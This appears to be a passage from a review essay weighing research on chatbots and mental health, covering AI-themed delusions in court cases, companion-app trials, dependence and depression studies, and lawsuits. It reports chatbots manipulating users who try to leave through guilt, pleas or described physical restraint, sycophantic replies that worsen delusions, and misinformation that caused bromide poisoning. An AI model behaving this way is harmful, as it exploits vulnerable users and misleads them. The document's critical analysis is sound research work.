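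The chat logs also weaken the case that ChatGPT caused the patient's relapse. She found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues report that her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. She again believed that she was in touch with her brother, and now also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. Her earlier conversations may have supplied the theme of the relapse, even though the later ones did little to cause it.

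Even a relapse in which only the chatbot use had changed could be misleading, because a person may go back to the chatbot as a result of starting to become ill again. Better evidence would come from many patients whose treatment stayed the same, some of whom returned to their chatbots and some of whom did not. If those who returned relapsed more often, and had been sleeping and thinking normally when they returned, there would be much stronger reason to suspect that the chatbot contributed.

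A single patient can sometimes be enough to establish a cause. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises the case of a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide because of a chatbot's misinformation. He developed paranoia and hallucinations. Doctors already knew that bromide is poisonous and can cause these symptoms, so one episode was enough to identify the cause. The effect of a flattering conversation on the mind is much less well understood.

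Abesadze and colleagues found that earlier illness, drug use and poor sleep recur in the published reports, as they do in the cases above. The 35 "cases" in their review are publications, including opinion pieces and other reviews, rather than individual patients.

### AI-themed delusions in court

The most serious outcomes may appear in court records before they appear in medical journals. Hudon and Pagé, in *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, searched the published decisions of Quebec's courts and tribunals up to the end of 2025 and found 29 about people with psychotic disorders whose delusions involved AI or related technology. Persecution by AI was a theme in 14 of them, and 8 involved grandiose claims to have created, mastered or uniquely understood AI. In 20 of the 29, the person had been violent towards others, which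 is unsurprising because the courts had to consider whether each person was dangerous or needed restrictions or treatment.

Hudon and Pagé compared people whose whole delusion centred on AI with people for whom AI was a side detail. Violence was recorded for 12 of the 15 people with AI at the centre and 8 of the other 14. The odds of violence were 2.9 times as high when AI was central, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 13.5, which is compatible with anything from a modest decrease in risk to a large increase.

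The courts linked the violence directly to beliefs about AI in 9 of the 15 decisions where AI was central, compared with 2 of the other 14. The difference is statistically significant, but it partly follows from how the groups were defined. Hudon and Pagé could class AI as central because the person used it to justify their behaviour, so people in that group were bound to blame AI more often.

People with AI at the centre of their delusions also seemed to lack insight and refuse treatment more often, but these differences could be due to chance too. Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent, such as the 17 people it lists as refusing treatment or not following it, when its two groups add up to only 13. When the tribunals explained why someone was dangerous, they rarely gave AI as a main reason. They cited continuing symptoms, missed medication, drug use and earlier violence, as they would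 have done for a delusion that didn't involve AI.

These findings do not measure the effect of talking to a chatbot. A man who believes that an AI has implanted a device in him qualified for the study even if he had never used one. To learn whether chatbots make violence more likely, researchers would need to know which of these people had used a chatbot and what it had written to them.

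## Whether treating a chatbot as a partner or friend causes harm

Warnings about AI companions often fail to distinguish between calling a chatbot a boyfriend or wife, using one for company, and having nobody else to confide in. A woman may flirt with a chatbot every evening and still have a husband and close friends. A widower may talk to one about football and speak to nobody else all week. If the chatbot confirmed a strange suspicion, the woman's husband or friends might question it, but the widower would have nobody to do so.

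Many users of companion apps fit only one of these descriptions. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Americans who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 59.4% of them were not single. About a year later, the team reached 331 people who were still using chatbots. Of these, 42.3% described the chatbots as supportive companions, but only 3.6%, about a dozen people, as romantic or intimate partners.

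### How these relationships begin

Members of the Reddit forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied had often started using chatbots for practical tasks. For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 American users of companion apps, whom they found through online groups such as "Replika: Romantic Relationships" on Facebook. One became curious because friends were using Replika. Others began when they were lonely or working from home. Some then gave the chatbot a personality that met a personal need. A man whose girlfriend had died chose a celebrity character whose positive replies reminded him of her, and he told it everything. By the last stage, users saw the chatbot as an irreplaceable confidant and dreaded losing it.

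Yuan and colleagues adapted these stages from a theory of human relationships. They interviewed only people who were still using the apps, so their sample leaves out anyone who lost interest.

Zhang and colleagues' second survey gives better evidence that frequent use can turn into companionship. People who had made the chatbot a larger part of their daily lives at the start were, a year later, using it more for company and telling it more about themselves. This held after the team adjusted for how much they had confided in it at the start and whether company had been their main reason for using it.

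### Ten minutes a day with Replika

Surveys cannot easily separate the effect of a chatbot from people's reasons for choosing one, but a randomised trial can, because chance decides who gets the chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Having a comparison group without a chatbot is an advantage over the four-week MIT and OpenAI trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), in which everyone used one.

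Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in satisfaction with their social lives or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. More vulnerable chatbot users, who were lonelier and had more mental health problems, reported no larger effects than the others. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores vary, and 0.45 is a moderate effect in psychology.)

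After one and two weeks, the chatbot users felt a stronger need for company, support or someone to talk to, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the word-game players. By day 21 the gap was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the stronger need as a wish to connect with other people, but the questions did not specify human company.

The researchers think a chatbot's effect depends on anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as feelings or consciousness to something that isn't human. People who wanted company more at the start attributed more of these qualities to Replika (a correlation of 0.40). Those who did so reported larger effects on their relationships (0.52), which they mostly considered good, but their scores on a separate measure of social health were no different. People weren't randomly assigned to see Replika as human,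 and some may simply give high ratings to everything. Even people who played word games reported larger effects on their relationships if they attributed more of a mind to the games.

Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who replied had kept using Replika, compared with 40 of 65 people in the word-game group who had kept playing. Companion apps clearly do not make everyone who tries them dependent. But Wordle is a tough comparison because its daily puzzle encourages players to return, and six of the 14 were still using Replika a month later. The trial was too small to show whether a few percent of users become dependent.

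### The same model made warmer or colder

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's manner matters. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its replies in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made Meta's Llama 3.1 joke, express emotion, claim experiences of its own and show interest in a relationship. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

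The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from coldest to warmest. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal and emotional topics and others about politics. The table compares people who used a warm version with those who used a cold one.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
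| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points out of 100 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, well-being) | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (loneliness, social contact) | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

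The last two rows are good evidence that a chatbot's friendly manner does not by itself damage the average person's mental health within a month. The margins of error are narrow enough to rule out all but a tiny average harm. Any average benefit over the month is also likely to be small, although participants felt somewhat better immediately after talking to a warm version.

Kirk and colleagues' result on consciousness is more relevant to delusions. Moore and colleagues could not tell from the logs of harmed users whether a chatbot's warmth had contributed to the belief that it was sentient. Kirk and colleagues assigned the warm chatbot at random, so the warmth did cause the shift toward seeing AI as conscious. In a separate group of 1,506 people, a single conversation had no such effect a month later. Most participants still did not think AI was conscious, and an average shift of five points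 is very far from a conviction like the one Jonathan Gavalas allegedly held.

People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Developers who train chatbots on people's ratings of short conversations will therefore overestimate how much users want warmth in the long run. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off. The team also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models tended to be warmer, and the typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

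For 23% of participants, sadness at the end of conversations increased while enjoyment fell, which Kirk and colleagues call a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one. When they compared warm conversations about emotional topics with cold ones about politics, it was one more for every 11. "Dependency" seems too strong, though. Average sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and a person can be sorry that something is ending without needing it for emotional stability.

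People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the politics group was slightly better off. Discussing emotional topics may therefore have failed to improve emotional health rather than harmed it, but people were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or twenty.

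### A chatbot or another student

Whether a chatbot helps a lonely person also depends on what that person would otherwise be doing. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after the conversations than before. Their loneliness also fell gradually over the week, but this may be partly because the study's daily check-ins seemed caring. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes the relief as short-term rather than lasting. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and found that evidence of lasting relief from companion chatbots was still emerging.

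Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot or another randomly chosen student, or to write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among students paired with another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Dunn compares chatbots to crisps, which she thinks are fine for someone who has nothing else but should not replace more nourishing food.

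The comparison may have favoured the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the paired students had first met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other friends, which is a real advantage of human company but means the trial did not test conversation alone. The result is most relevant to people who could have either kind of company, and less relevant to someone who is housebound and has no stranger willing to text them.

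### Whether loneliness comes before the chatbot

Lonely users may have been lonely before they turned to a chatbot. To find out whether loneliness or social chatbot use comes first, Folk and Dunn followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026). According to Hedrih, 2,149 people completed at least one of four surveys, and 979 completed all of them. In each survey, 26% to 30% had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months.

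The results suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who used chatbots more in one survey tended to feel more isolated by the next. But the second finding rests on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but the reverse effect was not significant. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. They also counted asking for advice on life decisions as social use, so their findings are not only about people who treat a chatbot as a friend.

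Yuan and colleagues used Reddit posts to study the same problem. They matched 1,984 Replika users with people who had posted similar things but used forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, about voice assistants, or about films and cute animals. They compared each Replika user's posts from the year before their first post on a Replika forum with those from the year after, then subtracted the change in each comparison group to remove trends that affected everyone. The share of posts that a language classifier labeled lonely rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups. The share labeled suicidal rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points more.

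These increases are worrying, but Replika may not have caused them. A man who downloads the app after a divorce would probably write more about loneliness that year anyway, and matching him with someone who had posted similar things before the divorce would not account for the divorce. The researchers collected each person's whole Reddit history, so a post on a Replika forum about having been lonely could itself raise the score. A person's first post on such a forum may also come long after their first conversation with Replika. Some users may have joined the forums because they were upset that Replika's maker removed erotic role play in early 2023, near the start of the study period.

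Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots lower well-being by replacing time with other people. In their second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The effect is very small. Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through less time with others. The study measured time with others only in the second survey, so it cannot show that this time fell after chatbot use rose. Depression during the year might have led some people to stop going out and chat more with chatbots. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people took the second survey, mostly because many had left the website that recruited them.

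The same group's earlier survey of Character.AI users, covered in Stanford's August 2026 account, points more directly to the lack of other contact. According to Yuan and colleagues, intensive use and frequent self-disclosure were associated with lower well-being, particularly among people with little offline support. This fits the worry about the widower better than the one about the married woman. But people may confide in a chatbot because they are already unhappy and have nobody else to tell, so the survey does not show that confiding in it lowered their well-being.

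### Apps that discourage users from leaving

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye with messages that make it harder to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) collected 200 replies from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. Two people judged whether each reply was manipulative, for instance because it made the user feel guilty or described physically holding them back.

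The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. A sixth app, the wellness app Flourish, produced none. The audit does not show whether the companies designed these replies or the models learned them from fiction about jealous lovers. Flourish's result suggests that a developer can avoid them in either case.

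The team then tested whether such replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Each person received a randomly chosen reply and could then leave or continue.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds |
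| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
| A demand for an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| A complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds |

People stayed because the hint made them curious or because several of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. One participant reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

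An extra minute of conversation is not a serious harm. No participant had used the chatbot for more than 15 minutes, so the experiments did not test whether months of such replies lead to dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* predicts that these messages will affect attached users more, because leaving would mean abandoning someone who seems to need them. That is plausible but untested. The hint is probably the most troubling tactic, since it kept people talking longest and, in a later experiment, did not make participants any more inclined to give up the app than a neutral goodbye did. The pleas raise a different problem by implying that the chatbot has feelings.

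### When a companion changes or disappears

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, users who were attached to a persona running on that model could no longer talk to it in the same form. Reactions to two earlier changes suggest how this can affect people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* compares Reddit posts from before and after Replika lost erotic role play, and from before and after OpenAI replaced its older model with GPT-5. Negative posts increased both times, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that their companion's personality had gone completely. In both groups, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

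The same researchers asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion. Users expected to mourn it more than any other technology but less than a pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed than if they lost other products. They also felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to anyone, including strangers. Most GPT-4o users probably did not grieve for it, but it had so many users that even a small share could be a large number of people.

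Users' grief shows that a company can hurt people who are attached to its chatbot through a decision it makes for unrelated reasons. The consequences are sometimes grave, as they were for the Florida man in Torous's typology who lost a ChatGPT persona. But grief doesn't show that the relationship was bad for the user, since people also grieve for friends and dogs. The way a chatbot says goodbye may matter too. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, although it took extra time. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

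### From assigned companions to chosen partners

The trials by Guingrich and Graziano and by Kirk and colleagues make it unlikely that a few weeks of moderate, friendly conversation harm the average adult. They are much weaker evidence about someone who has chosen a chatbot as a husband or girlfriend, because they didn't assign anyone a romantic partner, and talking to a warm chatbot is different from having a romance with one. Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants not to share sensitive details with Replika, whereas the bereaved man told his chatbot girlfriend everything.

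Participants also spent little time with the chatbots. Ten minutes a day for 21 days comes to three and a half hours, about a quarter of what Allan Brooks averaged in one day with ChatGPT. The participants knew that the conversations were part of a study with an end date. People who choose a chatbot partner may get more comfort from it than paid participants do because they want it, or more harm because they have fewer people to turn to. The trials could therefore underestimate both the benefits and the dangers of a chosen relationship.

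There is little evidence on whether romance itself causes harm. The 19 harmed users often exchanged romantic messages with chatbots, but the study had no comparison group. Buck and Maheux's survey cannot show whether romance or the risk of psychosis came first, and Zhang and colleagues' follow-up included only about a dozen romantic users. The evidence that it is harmful to have no other close contact is somewhat stronger, because human company outperformed a chatbot in Dunn's trial and weaker survey evidence suggests the same. For now, a clinician would learn more from asking patients who else they talk to than from asking whether they love the chatbot.

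A more relevant trial would recruit people who already have chatbot partners and ask half of them, chosen at random, to stop using them for a month. But some would grieve, and their distress could make the relationship look more beneficial than it was. Researchers could avoid this by letting everyone keep their chatbot and helping a random half see other people more often. If that half kept their romances but became less lonely and less convinced that the chatbot was conscious, the lack of other company would be a more likely source of harm than the romance.

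## Whether heavy use causes dependence, loneliness or low mood

Allan Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT, and long hours are the most visible feature of many of the worst cases. A daily limit is an obvious safeguard because companies can easily count hours, but it would help only if the time itself does damage. Most research on that question concerns people who used a chatbot for minutes a day.

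### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 American adults. Participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Someone assigned personal topics might ask for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for, while someone assigned impersonal topics might ask to discuss how history shaped modern technology.

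The team measured four outcomes by questionnaire. Eight questions covered loneliness, and six covered socialising, for example by asking how many friends a person had heard from that week. Five statements measured emotional dependence, such as "I always need the chatbot to be available". Eleven measured problematic use, including lost sleep, neglected tasks, hiding the habit from family and failed attempts to cut down.

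Most people scored close to the minimum. After the first week, the average was 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, where 1 means disagreeing with every statement and 5 means agreeing with them all. Neither average changed significantly over the following three weeks. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly, by about 0.02 points a week. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the team could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes.

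People who spent more time with ChatGPT did worse on all four measures. The table compares someone whose daily time was one standard deviation above average with someone whose time was average, after adjusting for starting score, age, gender and assigned group.

| Outcome | Scale | Difference | What the difference amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | +0.10 | Half a step on one of 5 questions |
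| Problematic use | 1–5 | +0.04 | Under half a step on one of 11 questions |
| Loneliness | 1–4 | +0.03 | A quarter of a step on one of 8 questions |
| Socialising | 0–5 | −0.05 | A third of a step on one of 6 questions |

A step is the gap between one answer and the next. The difference in dependence is the same as if half the people with above-average use had answered one step higher on a single question. These effects are small on average, but a few people may have changed a lot.

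### Who chose to talk for longer

Participants were randomly assigned a voice and a topic, but they chose how long to talk after the first five minutes. Someone who fell out with a close friend in the second week might both talk for longer and end the month lonelier, however lonely they were at the start. The problematic-use questionnaire also has an item on whether people spend more and more time with the chatbot, so heavier users will tend to score higher whether or not anything is wrong.

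The link with loneliness is the least secure. When Fang and colleagues also controlled for personal characteristics, such as a tendency to avoid one's own emotions, people who used the chatbot for longer were not significantly lonelier, but they still showed more dependence and problematic use.

The published margins of error may also be too narrow. The main results table lists 981 people, but its degrees of freedom fit about 4,900 observations, as if the analysis had counted each person five times. If so, the true margins are a little more than twice as wide as the published ones. The links with dependence and problematic use would still be clearly distinguishable from zero, and the link with loneliness less clearly so. A separate analysis of the weekly surveys, which accounted for repeated answers from the same person, found smaller links of 0.03 for dependence and 0.02 for problematic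 use.

The effects of voice and topic should be more reliable, because the team randomised them, but they are not robust either. In the main analysis, people who used either voice were slightly less dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly less dependent but slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. In the analysis of the weekly surveys, none of these differences was significant.

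The main analysis also compares people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, which partly undoes the randomisation. The expressive voice led people to use ChatGPT for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen for a text user, while six minutes was typical in the expressive-voice group.

The bigger limitation is that participants used the chatbot so little. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, about a thirtieth of Brooks's daily total. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study. The team excluded anyone who skipped the task three days in a row, so the results leave out people who got bored and perhaps some who found the conversations upsetting.

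### A small group has most of the emotional conversations

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) divided the same participants into ten groups by total time. In the groups with the longest use, dependence and problematic use rose significantly and socialising fell significantly. This fits the idea that averages hide a minority who are doing worse, but these participants also chose how long to use the chatbot, so longer use may not have caused the changes.

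For the same paper, a language model checked more than three million conversations from ordinary ChatGPT users for emotional signs, such as affection towards the chatbot or requests for support. No person read them. The team looked most closely at about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most signs, most of these users showed the sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

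Emotional use is unusual even among people who talk to ChatGPT a great deal. A limit on hours would mostly affect people who use it for other things, such as practising Spanish or asking about recipes. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy voice users were only slightly more likely than a random sample of voice users to call ChatGPT a friend, and only a minority of each group did.

Among heavy users with at least 14 days of use, the share of conversations with signs of emotion mostly stayed level or fell, though it rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives caused the rise. An emotional conversation isn't evidence of dependence, since someone may confide in ChatGPT on a bad evening and not think about it again.

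Comparisons between people who chose how to use a chatbot can be misleading. Among ordinary users, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations were more emotional. Ordinary users probably type when they have a document to edit and talk when they want a chat, so the choice of voice reflects what they already wanted, and the number of minutes they spend may too.

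### Why people use a chatbot

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) tested whether people's reasons for using AI predict later trouble better than how much they use it. The participants came from an earlier experiment in summer 2024. For five weeks, 89 people spent at least ten minutes a day with an assigned chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Pi, talking through personal struggles, managing stress and trying to build an emotional connection. Another 60 used the internet and AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot, but dependence did not measurably rise in either group.

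A year later, 114 of the 149 participants answered a follow-up survey. The two groups did not differ significantly in dependence or in problematic use, which averaged 1.68 in the group with assigned chatbots and 1.52 in the other on a scale from 1 to 5. The group with assigned chatbots was somewhat lonelier (6.4 against 5.6 on a scale from 3 to 9). Because the team compared eight outcomes, one difference of that size could well be due to chance.

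At the end of the original experiment, participants also rated four motives for using AI: escaping from stress or problems, company, entertainment, and practical aims such as learning or finding information. People who rated any of these motives higher tended to score higher on problematic use a year later. Someone whose overall motivation was one standard deviation above average scored 0.37 points higher. People who gave any weight to escape or company scored about half a point higher than people who gave none. The sample was too small to show that one motive mattered more than another.

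The figure of 0.37 isn't comparable with the 0.04 that Fang and colleagues found for daily time, because they adjusted for participants' problematic use at the start, while Suh and colleagues measured it only at the end. In Suh and colleagues' study, a participant who was already losing sleep over a chatbot in August 2024 would count as evidence that the prediction was right, even though nothing had changed.

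The team then looked for what connects motives with problematic use. The follow-up survey asked how often people used AI and whether they used it to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties, which the researchers call emotional purpose. They estimated how strongly motivation was linked to emotional purpose, and how strongly emotional purpose was linked to problematic use among people with equal motivation. Multiplying these two estimates gives the part of the link between motivation and problematic use that emotional purpose accounts for. With every measure in standard deviations, the total link between overall motivation and problematic use was 0.54.

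- Through emotional purpose: 0.58 × 0.55 = 0.32, or about 60% of the total.
- Through frequency of use: 0.33 × 0.29 = 0.10, or about 18%.

For every motive, including the practical one, emotional purpose accounted for more of the link than frequency did. A student who starts using ChatGPT for statistics homework may later tell it about a break-up, and the emotional use would then be the greater concern. This order of events is only a guess, because the team did not ask about purpose in 2024 and measured purpose, frequency and problematic use in the same survey. People who have already lost control of their use may also turn to the chatbot for comfort, including about that loss of control. Suh and colleagues treat the percentages as a ranking and warn that they are unstable in such a small sample.

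The comparison between emotional purpose and frequency was also uneven. One of the problematic-use questions asks about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which nearly duplicates emotional purpose, although the result held when the team removed that question. Frequency came from a single rating for whichever AI service the person used most. The top answer was "multiple times per day", which could describe both someone who checks three facts a day and someone who talks through the night. A cruder measure will usually look less important, so the study shows that emotional purpose outperformed a rough measure of frequency, but it provides little evidence about hours of use.

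Few participants had a serious problem. Seven scored above the midpoint of the problematic use scale, and none averaged 4 or more. The people who dropped out were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and more of them had reported a mental health condition (74% compared with 47%). The study may therefore have lost some of the participants most relevant to its question.

The two experiments also make it harder to argue that using a chatbot for emotional reasons causes dependence. Fang and colleagues assigned some people personal topics, and the 2024 experiment assigned emotional conversations for five weeks, yet neither produced more dependence. Perhaps people who turn to a chatbot to manage their feelings are already struggling, which leads to both the emotional use and the loss of control. Or perhaps an assigned chat about gratitude is too unlike a conversation that someone starts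 because they can't bear to be alone. I would not expect five weeks of assigned chats to reproduce that, but the results do count against the idea that emotional conversation is habit-forming for anyone who tries it.

### Imitating a trial of AI use and depression

Researchers have studied low mood in much larger samples than dependence or loneliness. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people. Daily users scored about 1.1 points higher for depressive symptoms than people who did not use AI, a difference that HealthDay's *Greater generative AI use tied to more depressive symptoms* (2026) describes as modest. Because people were surveyed only once, the study could not show whether the AI use or the symptoms came first.

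The same researchers then tried to get closer to cause, in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026). They used a method called target trial emulation, which makes existing data imitate an experiment that nobody ran. It generally works like this:

1. Researchers describe the trial they would like to run: who could join, which habits it would compare, when the clock would start and what they would measure at the end.
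2. They find people in existing data who could have joined, and sort them by what they were doing when the clock started.
3. They adjust for differences between the groups, often by weighting. If most frequent AI users are young, for example, each older frequent user counts for more.
4. They compare the groups at the end, as they would in a real trial.

Measuring AI use first and depression later has an advantage over a single survey, because depression in January cannot have caused someone's AI use the previous summer. Depression already present that summer could have caused it, which is why adjusting for earlier depression matters.

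Perlis and colleagues used three waves of a national survey, from June 2024 to January 2025, to compare people who used generative AI at least several times a week with people who used it less or not at all. They measured depression with a standard nine-question questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. At follow-up, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than the others (confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher), so there was no sign that frequent use made people more depressed.

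The upper end of the interval is well below the 1.1-point association in the earlier survey, so an average effect that large looks unlikely, at least for use several times a week. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers as suggesting that confounding may explain the earlier finding.

The study can't rule out serious harm to a few people. Suppose, hypothetically, that frequent use raised the depression score of one user in fifty by 10 points, enough to take someone from good health to moderate depression, and did not affect the rest. The average would rise by 0.2 points, well inside the interval. The team looked for groups who responded differently and found none, but such a search can find only groups that the survey's questions distinguish. If the effect depends on having nobody else to talk to at night, for example, the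 team could not detect that without a question about it.

Frequent use was also a very broad category. It included both an accountant who used AI for spreadsheets three times a week and someone who talked to a chatbot all night, and users like the accountant must have greatly outnumbered the others. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants (16.3%) returned for the follow-up. If people who became depressed were less likely to answer another survey, and AI use had contributed to their depression, the comparison would have missed some of the harm.

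Even careful design cannot fully solve these problems. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy*, a review that covers the same method in medicine, notes that target trial emulation cannot correct for missing data, poor measurement or unrecorded confounders. *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* reports that researchers still disagree about how well emulated trials reproduce the results of real ones.

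A small trial also suggests that talking to ChatGPT is not depressing in itself, at least in the short term. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compared a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no chatbot over three weeks. Depressive symptoms fell in both chatbot groups relative to the group with no chatbot. The trial tested whether chatbots could help with mood and did not test heavy use.

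### Hours, purpose or loss of control

Loss of control is the best supported of the three as a marker of trouble. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which includes 36 papers on dependence, reports that problematic use is associated with mental health symptoms. In the follow-up by Suh and colleagues, problematic use correlated with loneliness at the time (0.29) but had almost no correlation with loneliness a year earlier (0.03). Problematic use also tends to last. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who scored one point higher on problematic use after the first week scored 0.72 points higher at the end. Their final scores were far more strongly related to these early scores than to daily time spent using the chatbot.

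Part of this is true by definition, because questions about lost sleep and neglected work are bound to identify people who are being harmed. Such a questionnaire is useful for recognising a problem, but it does little to explain the cause. It can also miss someone who, like Brooks, may see no reason to stop.

Using a chatbot to manage feelings could be a more useful early sign of a problem, because it can begin long before a person loses control of their use. So far, the evidence comes mainly from 114 people who were surveyed only once, few of whom had a problem. Many people also use a chatbot for comfort and can stop.

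The evidence of harm is weakest for hours of use. In these studies, people who spent more time with chatbots were slightly more dependent on them, and frequent use had no detectable effect on depression. These findings, along with the null results from trials of companion apps, are a good reason not to worry about someone who talks to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a day. They are not reassuring about someone who talks to it for fourteen hours a day, because that leaves little time for sleep or other people and may also change how the chatbot replies.

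## Whether the danger lies in the user's topic or the chatbot's reply

If a man writes that God has chosen him to lead humanity, one chatbot may ask how he has been sleeping, while another may help him plan how to do it. Plaintiffs, state attorneys general and some researchers therefore argue that the danger comes from how companies build chatbots rather than from the topics users raise.

### The lawsuits and the companies' answer

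In November 2025, two legal groups announced lawsuits accusing ChatGPT of emotional manipulation, worsening delusions and encouraging suicide. A month later, the attorneys general of 42 US states demanded that AI companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs", according to Moore and colleagues in *DelusionEval*. Both terms describe the chatbot's replies rather than the user's topic.

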